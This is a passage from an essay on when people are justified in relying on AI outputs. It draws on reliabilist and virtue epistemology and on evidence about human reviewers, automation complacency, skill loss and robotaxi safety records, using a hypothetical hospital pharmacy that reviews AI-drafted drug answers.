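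This test needs care with AI systems that can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a system recommends a fatal combination in 30% of its answers to a question. After one such answer, a second run has a 70% chance of looking fine, even though the fault is systematic. If the question is rerun ten times, the chance that the error never reappears is only about 3%. An assessor should therefore repeat a dangerous question many times before concluding that the error was bad luck. Durán's indicators also have no weights, so two assessors can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether a system is reliable.

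### Who reads the result

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general approach but think it needs to take more account of people. They distinguish computer reliability, which is how often the machine's results are correct, from human-computer reliability, which is how often people form true beliefs from those results. Only the second bears directly on whether a user's beliefs are justified.

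Their main example is a rescue robot that helps police officers deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The robot's radiation map covers solid objects but not, for example, a contaminated laboratory where other materials emit the radiation. An officer who knows this can use the map reliably, but one who doesn't may rely on it and walk into danger.

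If Schmidt and Blatt are right, the hospital cannot treat a success rate measured with its most experienced pharmacists as a property of the software. The assessor needs results for the kind of person who will do the job, and needs to know how the clinicians who read the released answers interpret them. Schmidt and Blatt add that when the moral stakes are higher, assessors should set a higher threshold and give fuller reasons for their verdict.

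Few clinicians or patients could carry out such an assessment themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt give a central role to certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Developers would give the certifier a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems they expect and how they have addressed them. The certifier would also look at how people use the system and how well their training prepares them. But a certificate is only as informative as the tests behind it, and a clinician would learn little more from one without error rates than from a label reading "reviewed by a human".

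### Past complementarity as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues go further and treat the person and the AI system, working together under a fixed procedure, as the process that computational reliabilism should assess. A third party, such as a patient, is then justified in accepting their joint answer if that process is reliable. It counts as evidence of reliability if the pair have repeatedly outperformed both the person alone and the AI system alone.

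In one of their examples, a mathematics student called Jack uses a free AI system that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and checks the results against his textbooks. Jack often catches the system's mistakes, and it sometimes catches his. His friend Lloyd has some reason to accept their joint answers, but would have little reason to accept the system's answers alone. An unreliable AI system can be part of a reliable process if the procedure limits the harm its errors do.

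Ferrario and colleagues think complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI system never makes a mistake, nobody can improve on it, but a person who accepts its answers will always be right. A person who is right 50% of the time and a machine that is right 55% of the time might reach 60% together. That would be complementarity, but nobody should rely on a pair that is wrong 40% of the time.

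To establish past complementarity, the hospital has to measure how often the supervised system is right, and that rate is already direct evidence of reliability. Learning that the pharmacists alone would have scored 92% does not raise the system's 94.7%. The comparison mainly shows whether the hospital needs both parts. It may also give some reason to expect the pair to do well on new questions, because a consistent gain over both parts suggests that each corrects the other's mistakes. But the hospital can confirm this more easily by looking at the corrections themselves.

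A study that compares a supervised system with its parts has to record more than the final answers. A hospital that stores only the released answer can't later tell who corrected whom. Ferrario and colleagues want a record of the procedure, what the person and the AI system each predicted, how those predictions changed, and what the pair finally decided. They also want results for different groups of patients, because an overall gain can hide a loss for one group.

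They also propose that an institution set a minimum gain per unit of effort, and count complementarity as efficient only if the gain exceeds that minimum. Suppose reviewing a draft takes two minutes, so 1,000 drafts take about 33 hours. With the weaker pharmacists, the supervised system makes 27 fewer errors than its better part, or about 0.8 fewer for each hour of review. A hospital that required at least one error avoided per hour would call this inefficient. However, the better part here is the pharmacists working alone, and if they need ten minutes to answer a question from scratch, they would take about 167 hours. The hospital would be rejecting an arrangement that is more accurate and five times as fast, so it should compare the effort each alternative takes as well as its accuracy.

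## Checking whether the measured reliability still holds

The hospital's specialists marked answers to 1,000 past questions to measure the success rate. Clinicians will rely on the answers to next month's questions, and by then the supplier may have updated the AI system and the pharmacist may have twice as much to read. Anyone who applies the success rate to those answers needs to know which cases it describes and what has changed since.

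### Which cases should the figure cover?

Suppose 10 of 1,000 released answers are wrong. Of the 950 answers to routine questions, 2 are wrong. The other 50 questions are about transplant patients, whom the pharmacists rarely deal with, and 8 of those answers are wrong. The supervised system is right 99% of the time overall, 99.8% on routine questions and 84% on transplant questions.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which of these ranges should decide whether a belief is justified. His example is a user who simply believes what an image-recognition system tells her. The system may have been right on over 90% of its test images, but nearly every such system is unreliable across all the images that someone could feed it. Buijsman cites a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible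 poses, for example by taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. If reliability had to cover every possible input, nobody could get a justified belief from such a system. Buijsman thinks people clearly can, so he concludes that the range must be smaller.

One might instead keep the whole range and define the process more narrowly, which leads back to the generality problem. Buijsman replies that most proposed solutions to that problem classify processes by what goes on in the believer's head, and this user's mental process is the same whatever the input. He therefore restricts the cases to beliefs with similar content, formed from inputs similar to the actual one, and requires that the process do well on them for some reason other than luck. He discusses software that was about 99% accurate at classifying the gender of white men's faces but only 65% accurate for the group it handled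 worst. On his view, a user could be justified in believing the software's classifications for the first group but not the second.

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, argue that a process must do well across a much wider range of possible environments. In their example, which Buijsman borrows, Fortuna has seen only one barn, which was yellow, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in a district where all the yellow buildings are barns and many buildings of other colours are fakes. Her method works perfectly there, but she hardly seems justified. Buijsman answers that Fortuna's problem is luck, which his account already excludes, but he leaves explaining what makes reliability accidental to future work.

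Jack Lyons also resists small ranges. Someone who adds when asked to multiply will get 2 × 2 right, but Lyons thinks their belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is no better justified than their other answers. Buijsman agrees about this case. He says the range needs a minimum size, and that we must not choose the range by looking at where the process succeeds. Lyons goes further and thinks that if a birdwatcher identifies every species by the same mental process, her beliefs can be equally justified even though she is much better with some species than others.

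These views differ on the transplant questions. If justification requires 95% reliability, then on Buijsman's account a clinician would be justified in believing a routine answer but not one about a transplant patient. Lyons would presumably treat the two beliefs alike if the clinician accepts every answer in the same way. Henderson and Horgan would ask how reliable the process would be in other environments. At these error rates, accuracy would fall to 95% if transplant questions made up about 30% of the total, and to 92% if they made up half.

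As with the night-time answers, a clinician with a transplant patient should act on the local figure, whichever theory of justification is right. A hospital about to open a transplant unit should also ask Henderson and Horgan's question, because its mix of cases will change. But the local figure rests on only 50 answers, 8 of them wrong, so the true accuracy on transplant questions could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Buijsman gives no rule for how similar two drug questions must be to count together, so someone who knows pharmacology has to decide whether a kidney patient belongs with the transplant cases.

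The range also has to cover a period of time. Buijsman mentions software that predicted demand for products accurately until the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, complains that reliabilists typically don't state the period over which they measure performance, and argues that every plausible choice of period has implausible consequences. He takes this as a reason to drop reliability from the theory of justification. A hospital can instead use the most recent period in which nothing important changed, provided it knows which changes are important.

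### When errors become rare

Improving an AI system can make its reviewer worse at catching errors, because the errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

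Professionals are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test session where a large share of the cases were positive. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the radiologists were being tested in the second setting. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a first-person account of the research, adds that the researchers chose the cases for the study, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many cancers the hospital misses.

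The overall share of targets can also hide the fact that one kind is rare and often missed. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in luggage, made by people playing a game. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people looked for particular objects and for anything in a broader category. They missed 23% of the category targets when the two kinds were equally common, and 37.5% when category targets were rarer. A pharmacist who often corrects doses may therefore still overlook an occasional wrong drug name.

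Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. When the experimenters let participants correct their last response, they caught many of their mistakes. Michael Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that allowing corrections helped less when the pictures looked more like real X-rayed luggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also examine less of each picture when targets are rare. Allowing corrections does not help with targets they never looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

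When errors become rarer, a reviewer's false-alarm rate can fall along with her catch rate, so she withholds fewer correct answers. Suppose the hospital installs the better model, which is wrong 1% of the time, and the pharmacist's catch rate drops from 70% to 50% while her false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 2%. If she withholds what she flags, 50 wrong answers in 10,000 reach clinicians, instead of the 30 the hospital would have predicted from her old rates. She also withholds 198 correct answers instead of 495. The released answers are right 99.5% of the time, which is better than the model's 99% but below the 99.7% the hospital would have promised.

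These rates are invented, and nearly all the experiments used pictures. A pharmacist who reads a paragraph and looks up a drug is doing a different task, so her catch rate may not fall by the same amount. The experiments still give the hospital a reason to measure the rate again when it changes the model, and a reason not to measure it on a batch in which half of the drafts are wrong.

### Can planted errors prevent the decline?

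Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the picture in two. Filming people improved their performance generally but left the effect intact. Money may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more often when rewards were unequal, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

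Adding more targets to a search task has repeatedly helped people find rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and the only one that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Becker and colleagues got the same benefit by scattering known targets through the task. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. The students found more of these Ts when the experimenters mixed in 50 trials with known targets. Wolfe's bursts also increased false alarms, but Becker's scattered targets did not.

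The pharmacy could copy this by planting errors, which it may already be doing to measure the catch rate. But Becker's extra trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, and planting one error in every 50 drafts would raise the share of drafts with an error far less. The planted targets also helped more when they resembled the real ones. When people looked for two letters, they improved most on the one that was planted more often. In another experiment, eye tracking indicated that the planted targets had drawn people's eyes towards similar shapes and had not made them search more of the display.

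If the hospital plants mostly dosage errors, the pharmacist may get better at catching those but not other errors. Her score on the planted errors would rise, and the hospital would overestimate her catch rate on real ones. The hospital should therefore vary the kinds of error it plants.

### Attention and skill

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes a related problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators had long been required to keep a log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge noted,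 and a pharmacist can tick a box just as inattentively.

Bainbridge was also concerned about operators' skill. An operator who has spent years watching a machine has had little practice at the task, yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is unusually hard. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

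The pharmacist who used to answer every question herself is like those first operators. Her catch rate this year partly reflects what she learned before the AI system arrived. Even if her catch rate holds, the hospital cannot assume that someone who has only ever reviewed drafts will do as well.

Some recent evidence suggests that doctors may lose skill after they start working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies by experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered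 only a few months on either side of the change, so any real loss of skill happened quickly.

In a trial relevant to the newcomers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The quiz measured what people learned in a single session, and some ways of using the assistant harmed learning much less than others.

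Neither study measured how well people review AI output. Budzyń's result is most relevant to how doctors perform alone when the AI system is unavailable. A hospital could find that its released answers are as accurate as ever while its pharmacists have become worse at answering questions unaided. It would notice the decline only during an outage, unless it occasionally asked them to answer a batch without drafts. Bainbridge similarly recommended that operators take manual control briefly on each shift or practise on a simulator.

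### More drafts than anyone can read

Reviewers can run out of time even if they remain as skilled as before. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

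Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
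| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through after only an AI review.

A similar decline would matter in the pharmacy even if the pharmacist read as carefully as before. With the weaker model and her usual rates, the released answers are 95.8% accurate if she reviews 89% of the drafts and withholds the ones she flags. If she reviews only 68%, accuracy drops to 94.3%, below the hospital's 95% requirement. If reviewers also hurry, the catch rate falls and accuracy drops further.

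He and colleagues found little sign that quality had suffered. They call the merge rate essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

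We can conclude little more than that from these rates. A steady merge rate may only mean that reviewers have become more lenient and approve work they would once have rejected. The merge rate was also not quite steady, as the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers rejected more or developers abandoned more. The revert rate depends on how many faults get through and how many of those somebody notices. Developers would revert 10 of every 1,000 changes if 40 were faulty and they found and undid a quarter of them, but also if 80 were faulty and they found and undid an eighth. A company's people might well find a smaller share of the faults if they read less of the code.

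The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. If a company merges three times as many changes and the same share are faulty, it will have three times as many faults. The total may matter more than the rate to users who encounter them.

The evidence is mixed on whether people neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they attracted slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Among contributors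 whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. An organisation that monitors only its average review rate could miss a few people whose work gets little review.

### The driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, who had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road about a second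 before the crash.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber could check recordings of their behaviour but rarely did, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

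That last decision should have prompted a new measurement. Even if Uber knew how safe its cars were with two people on board, it did not know whether one person would watch as well as two. Uber could have gone months without a crash and learned very little about this, because the operator was rarely needed to prevent a death.

### From a supervised record to a machine alone

Companies that run robotaxis usually begin with a person on board to supervise and later remove that person. Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat who could stop the car. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to the US road safety regulator, and the news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That month Tesla began carrying some passengers without a monitor in the car. Waymo has run cars without anyone at the wheel for years. It reports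 that these cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

These figures do not show which company's cars drive better. Tesla's 14 crashes include minor ones, while Waymo's 91% refers only to serious injuries. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash of that severity roughly once every four or five million miles, so even 800,000 miles without one would be weak evidence about serious injuries. Remote staff can advise Waymo's cars on request, so Waymo's record also comes from a supervised system, though one without a monitor on board.

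The more basic difficulty is that Tesla's crashes happened with a monitor present. Suppose a car makes 100 mistakes in a million miles that would each end in a crash if nobody intervened, and the monitor prevents 90 of the crashes. The record shows 10 crashes. Another car makes 20 such mistakes, and its less attentive monitor prevents half of the crashes. Its record also shows 10. Without monitors, the first car would crash 100 times and the second 20 times. In general, if *C* is the crash rate under supervision and *d* is the share of would-be crashes that the monitor prevents, the rate without the monitor is

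*C*/(1 − *d*).

The formula assumes that monitors cause no crashes themselves and that the car drives on the same roads after they leave. A good record is weaker evidence that the car is safe on its own when the monitor is better at preventing crashes. If the monitor prevented 99% of would-be crashes, 10 recorded crashes would correspond to 1,000 without the monitor.

A log of interventions limits how many crashes the monitor could have prevented. If the first car's monitor intervened 400 times, the car would have had between 10 and 410 crashes without the monitor, assuming that each intervention prevented at most one. Monitors often intervene when nothing bad would have happened, as they should, so the upper limit is usually far too high. A company can get a better estimate by simulating what the car would have done without each intervention.

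Waymo published an analysis of this kind in 2020, by Matthew Schwall and colleagues. It covered 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulations suggested there would have been 29 more if the operators had not taken over. By that estimate, contacts would have been about 2.6 times as frequent without the operators. The estimate depends on assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, and Waymo was assessing its own cars. But a reader still learns much more from the actual and simulated contacts together than from the actual ones alone.

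The hospital can measure its AI system's error rate without review more easily than a car company can, because it can grade the unchecked drafts it kept, and a wrong draft that stays in a file harms nobody. If a supplier offers the hospital's 99% record as evidence for an unreviewed version of the system, the buyer should ask for the error rate of those drafts.

### When to measure again

Several of these changes can follow from one decision. The hospital installs a better model, so the pharmacist sees fewer errors. Her managers notice that she makes fewer corrections and give her more drafts to read. She then answers fewer questions herself and gets less practice. Each step seems reasonable given the last measurement of her reliability, but the conditions have changed since it was taken.

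Waiting for the monthly error count to rise would be a poor way to detect a decline in reliability. Suppose specialists check 100 released answers a month, and accuracy falls from 96.6% to 94.3%. They would then find about 6 errors a month on average, instead of 3 or 4. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 8 or more, it will seldom raise a false alarm, but it will detect the decline in only about one month in five.

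The hospital will already know about some changes because it makes them itself. If it adopts a new version of the model, uses the system for a new group of patients, changes the rule about which drafts need review or cuts the number of reviewers, it should measure reliability again before anyone quotes the old figure. The supplier may also change the AI system without being asked, so the hospital's contract should require notice.

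Gradual changes usually appear first in how people work. The hospital can record how many drafts each pharmacist handles in an hour, how long each draft stays open and what share she flags. If a pharmacist's typical review shrinks from two minutes to 40 seconds, the drafts may have become easier or she may have stopped opening the reference book. Planting a batch of errors would help the hospital tell which. The hospital should look at these records separately for each pharmacist, each shift and each kind of question.

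If the hospital wants to stop reviewing a class of questions altogether, it should first mark a fresh sample of unreviewed drafts on exactly those questions. It could then release such drafts without review while specialists continue to check a sample. It could also keep a pharmacist available who still answers some of these questions herself, because the hospital will need someone who can take the work back if the error rate is too high.

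## Dividing the credit between machine, reviewer and system

Suppose the hospital has kept its measurements up to date and can show that 99% of its released answers are right. Clinicians then have a reason to rely on the answers, but the figure does not show who or what deserves credit for the right ones. A good model and an idle pharmacist could produce the same figure as a poor model and an excellent pharmacist.

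Three hypothetical pharmacists review an AI system's draft answers to clinicians' questions. In every 1,000 drafts, Ruth replaces 90 of the 100 wrong ones with correct answers, so clinicians receive 990 right answers. Nora knows as much pharmacology as Ruth but approves everything unread, so clinicians receive 900. Iris reads as carefully as Ruth but reviews only simple questions, and in her first month the AI system got all 300 of them right. Nora and Iris have identical correction logs because neither has changed anything.

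### Knowledge as an achievement

Philosophers such as Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Wayne Riggs think of knowledge as success through ability. On this credit theory, a person knows something only if her belief is true because of her own intellectual ability. Adam Green (2013), in *Evaluating distributed cognition*, compares knowledge to making a soufflé. A soufflé that rises through the cook's skill may taste no better than one that rises by accident, but we would rather have made the first. The theory explains why a lucky guess is not knowledge, and it offers an explanation of many Gettier cases, where luck makes the belief true.

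Sosa calls a performance accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it succeeds because of the skill. When Nora approves a correct draft, her approval is accurate but not adroit. Iris's approval is apt because she used her skill to recognize that the draft was correct. But the draft was correct before she opened it, so her skill doesn't explain why the answer is correct.

Credit theories have trouble with knowledge that somebody else supplies. Lackey (2007), in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*, describes Morris, who arrives at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east, and Morris believes this without hesitation. He seems to know where the tower is, but he is right mainly because of what the passer-by knows. A clinician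 who reads one of Ruth's corrections is in a similar position.

If knowledge requires only a little credit, Morris knows the way, but people in Gettier cases might also count as knowing, because they use their faculties too. If knowledge requires more credit, Morris does not know the way. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2009) considers her critics' defences of the theory and concludes that none succeeds.

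Greco replied that we need to know whether Morris can tell good informants from bad ones. If he can, that ability helps explain his success, and he earns credit for it. Few clinicians could meet this requirement, because answers Ruth has checked look the same on screen as answers Nora hasn't checked.

Adam Green thinks the requirement is too strict even for experts. In his example, Lydia measures the solar energy that reaches the atmosphere, at a time when global warming is still a new theory. She believes the theory because of her own results and what her subfield accepts. That basis is reliable only because of work in other fields that she cannot assess. Green adds that our conscious thinking similarly depends on unconscious processes that we cannot check, and that it would be absurd to deny us knowledge for that reason.

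Pritchard argues in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that knowledge requires meeting two separate conditions, one on ability and one on luck. In the version of the ability condition that Michaelian discusses, the believer's success must be creditable to her own agency "to a significant degree", but need not be mainly due to it. Morris meets this condition if he picked someone who looked like a local and would have rejected an obviously absurd answer. A clinician who receives an answer from Ruth could still fail the luck condition if she might just as easily have received one from Nora.

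Michaelian doubts that everyone who learns from others meets even the weaker ability condition. People who rely on outside help can contribute by choosing the source, setting up and maintaining the arrangement, and deciding whether to accept the result. Otto, a man with a failing memory in an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, does all of this with a notebook he fills and consults. Someone who asks a stranger for the time does very little of it. The clinician may do even less, because the hospital chose the AI system and organised the review.

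A reviewer's own success can raise the same difficulty. *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* (Vaesen, 2011) presents a counterexample to credit theories that involves reliance on external resources. An airport inspector called Sissi finds a bomb with a new scanner, but would have missed it with the old one. She works much as she did before, so the scanner seems to be the main reason for her success. Similarly, if Ruth began to catch more errors after the hospital gave her software that highlights unusual doses, the improvement would be due mainly to the software.

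### Temp's helper and the hidden reviewer

Temp, whose hidden helper keeps the room at whatever temperature his broken thermometer shows, is a standard example in favour of an ability condition on knowledge. He does not seem to know the temperature, and the natural explanation is that his success has nothing to do with his cognitive ability. A clinician who has never heard of Ruth also depends on a hidden helper who makes up for a machine's mistakes, so one might think the clinician is no better off than Temp.

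But Temp's helper, like Goldman's benevolent demon, changes the facts, whereas Ruth changes the answer. To do what the helper does, she would have to alter the patient to make the wrong draft true. A closer parallel to Ruth would be a helper behind the dial who moved the needle to the room's actual temperature. Then it would be much more natural to say that Temp knows how warm the room is. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, calls the issue the direction of fit problem and argues that Pritchard's own theory does not solve it.

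Temp is no more skilful when the helper moves the needle than when the helper heats the room. If knowledge had to come from his own ability alone, he would lack it in both cases. Anyone who thinks he gains knowledge when the helper moves the needle therefore has a reason to count the helper's ability too. The thermometer deserves no credit in either case, because its readings are random. The AI system deserves some, because 900 of its 1,000 drafts are right before Ruth reads them.

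### Crediting the people or the whole system

Adam Green counts other people's abilities in what he calls an extended credit theory. When someone knows something, the abilities behind her belief must deserve a high degree of credit, but some or most of those abilities can belong to others. He compares the knower to a role player on a sports team, who shares in a win she could never have achieved alone. The knower must still contribute something, and he admits it is hard to say how much.

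On this theory, Ruth and the clinician share the credit when Ruth corrects a draft. Nora contributes no skill, so if one of her 900 right answers gives a clinician knowledge, most of the credit must go to other people, such as the engineers who built the AI system and the pharmacologists whose texts they used. Iris's share is harder to determine, because she exercised skill before releasing each answer, but the clinicians would have received the same answers without her.

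Adam Green also tries to show that reliability is not enough. He imagines Dido, who lives in a world where non-conscious supercomputers do research by getting children to play games. Dido and the other children acquire true beliefs as reliably as Lydia does, but the machines are manipulating them. Green argues that Lydia's community deserves credit for its success and that the children do not. However, somebody presumably programmed the supercomputers. If that person's skill counts, Dido's beliefs also result from human ability, and the contrast is weaker than it looks. Whether the people behind an AI system earn credit for an answer that nobody reviewed likewise depends on whether their skill counts.

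In a later book, Adam Green distinguishes credit for making something good, for taking part in making it, and for possessing it. A coach gets credit for a win, for example, even if the quarterback ignored every call he made. In *The Social Contexts of Intellectual Virtue*, a review of that book, Thurow (2017) objects that possession is no achievement, since a bumbling coach whose players listen only to his assistant also has the win on his record. Thurow suggests asking what each person deserves credit for. Ruth deserves it for making 90 corrections and for correctly judging 900 drafts to be right. Iris deserves it for correctly judging her 300 drafts, and Nora deserves none.

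Thurow also points out that how much credit people deserve does not determine how well they know something. Morris earns little credit for his belief, but he may know where the tower is better than someone who found it by shaky map-reading. Similarly, a clinician who reads one of Ruth's answers may know it better than a colleague who works it out from half-remembered lectures, although the colleague deserves more credit.

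Page (2017), in *Defending virtue epistemology*, allows machines to share in the success. He argues that in cases like those of Morris and Sissi, the knower belongs to a larger information system whose abilities explain the success. He does not require the members of such a system to share a plan, so a clinician can belong to one with Ruth without knowing that Ruth exists. Every knower must still contribute adequately, but Page does not fully explain what counts as adequate.

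Page prefers "attribution" to "credit" because "credit" can also mean praise. Riggs's *Two problems of easy credit* (2009) uses the same distinction to answer Lackey. In Page's example, a woman commands her trained dog to maul people. The maulings are attributable to both the woman and the dog, but only the woman is to blame. A right answer can likewise be partly attributable to the AI system, even though nobody would praise the system for it. On this view, Nora's 900 right answers are attributable to the system, because its ability produced them and hers did not.

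Page also suggests a way to count Iris's work. He compares two people, Tom and Jerry, in a situation where nothing goes wrong. Jerry's success is more secure than Tom's because his abilities would also have made him right in more of the other situations that could easily have arisen. Page treats this added security as a greater contribution by Jerry to his success. By that reasoning, Iris contributed to every answer she approved. It seems clearer to say that she protected the clinicians against errors that happened not to occur, without making any answer right.

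### Can the machine share the credit?

Michaelian considers crediting people and machines together. This would make sense if the whole arrangement were an agent. Kirchhoff and Newsome propose a similar idea in *Distributed cognitive agency in virtue epistemology*. They question whether cognitive agency always belongs to individuals and argue that it can include social and cultural practices.

Michaelian rejects this kind of agency for arrangements that include machines. He quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere, who says we ordinarily think of agents as conscious beings who make plans and are responsible for what they do. Instruments are nothing like this. Michaelian accepts that a whole can be an agent when its parts are not, as in the case of a human being. But he sees no reason to add another agent here, because the people in these arrangements already supply whatever agency we need to talk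 about.

This is a good reason not to praise the AI system, but it is not an objection to attribution in Page's sense. How the AI system works helps explain why 900 drafts are right, whether or not the system is an agent. Michaelian assumes that credit requires agency, and Page uses "attribution" to avoid that assumption.

Michaelian also objects that credit theories are vague. Pritchard requires a significant degree of credit and Adam Green a high degree, but neither can say exactly how much that is. Even if only people can earn credit, we still have to weigh their contribution against the machine's. Michaelian therefore goes back to asking how reliable the process is. He concedes that the threshold for reliability is vague too, and suggests that there may be no real boundary between knowledge and other true beliefs, only beliefs formed more or less reliably.

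The vagueness is less serious for reliability, because a hospital can measure how often its answers are right without first choosing a threshold. There is no agreed way to measure credit. Suppose Ruth would answer 970 of the 1,000 questions correctly without the AI system. The hospital would then lose 90 right answers if it removed Ruth and 20 if it removed the AI system. These losses add up to 110, so they cannot be shares of the 990 right answers.

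A rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for game theory divides all 990 right answers between Ruth and the AI system. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Ruth adds 970 if she comes first and 90 if she comes second, so her share is 530, and the AI system's is 460. But if Nora could also answer 970 questions correctly by herself, her share under the same rule would be 485 of the 900 right answers that clinicians receive while she is on duty, even though she never used that ability.

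Giving up on credit also has a drawback, as Michaelian admits. He discusses Alvin, whose brain lesion reliably causes him to form true beliefs about sums. A simple reliabilist theory would count these beliefs as knowledge, though most people would not. Michaelian's approach suits a clinician who wants to know whether to rely on an answer, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to promote Ruth or retrain Nora, because that depends on what each of them did.

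### Who answers for the result

Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) starts from the widely accepted view that scientists have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, because they cannot check everything those colleagues do. Tools can disappoint scientists but, unlike colleagues, cannot betray their trust. Scientists have also used instruments they did not understand, but they could trust the people who designed and built them. With many AI systems, nobody can take that role, because the computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

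Koskinen considers three ways of fitting AI systems into science. The first is to settle for evidence that a system is reliable, or to redefine trust so that it applies to machines. She thinks computational reliabilism describes current practice well but leaves out responsibility. The second is to treat the AI system as a quasi-agent, which scientists depend on as they would on a colleague even though it cannot be responsible for anything. The third is to treat a scientist and an AI system as one extended agent, with the human part responsible for the whole.

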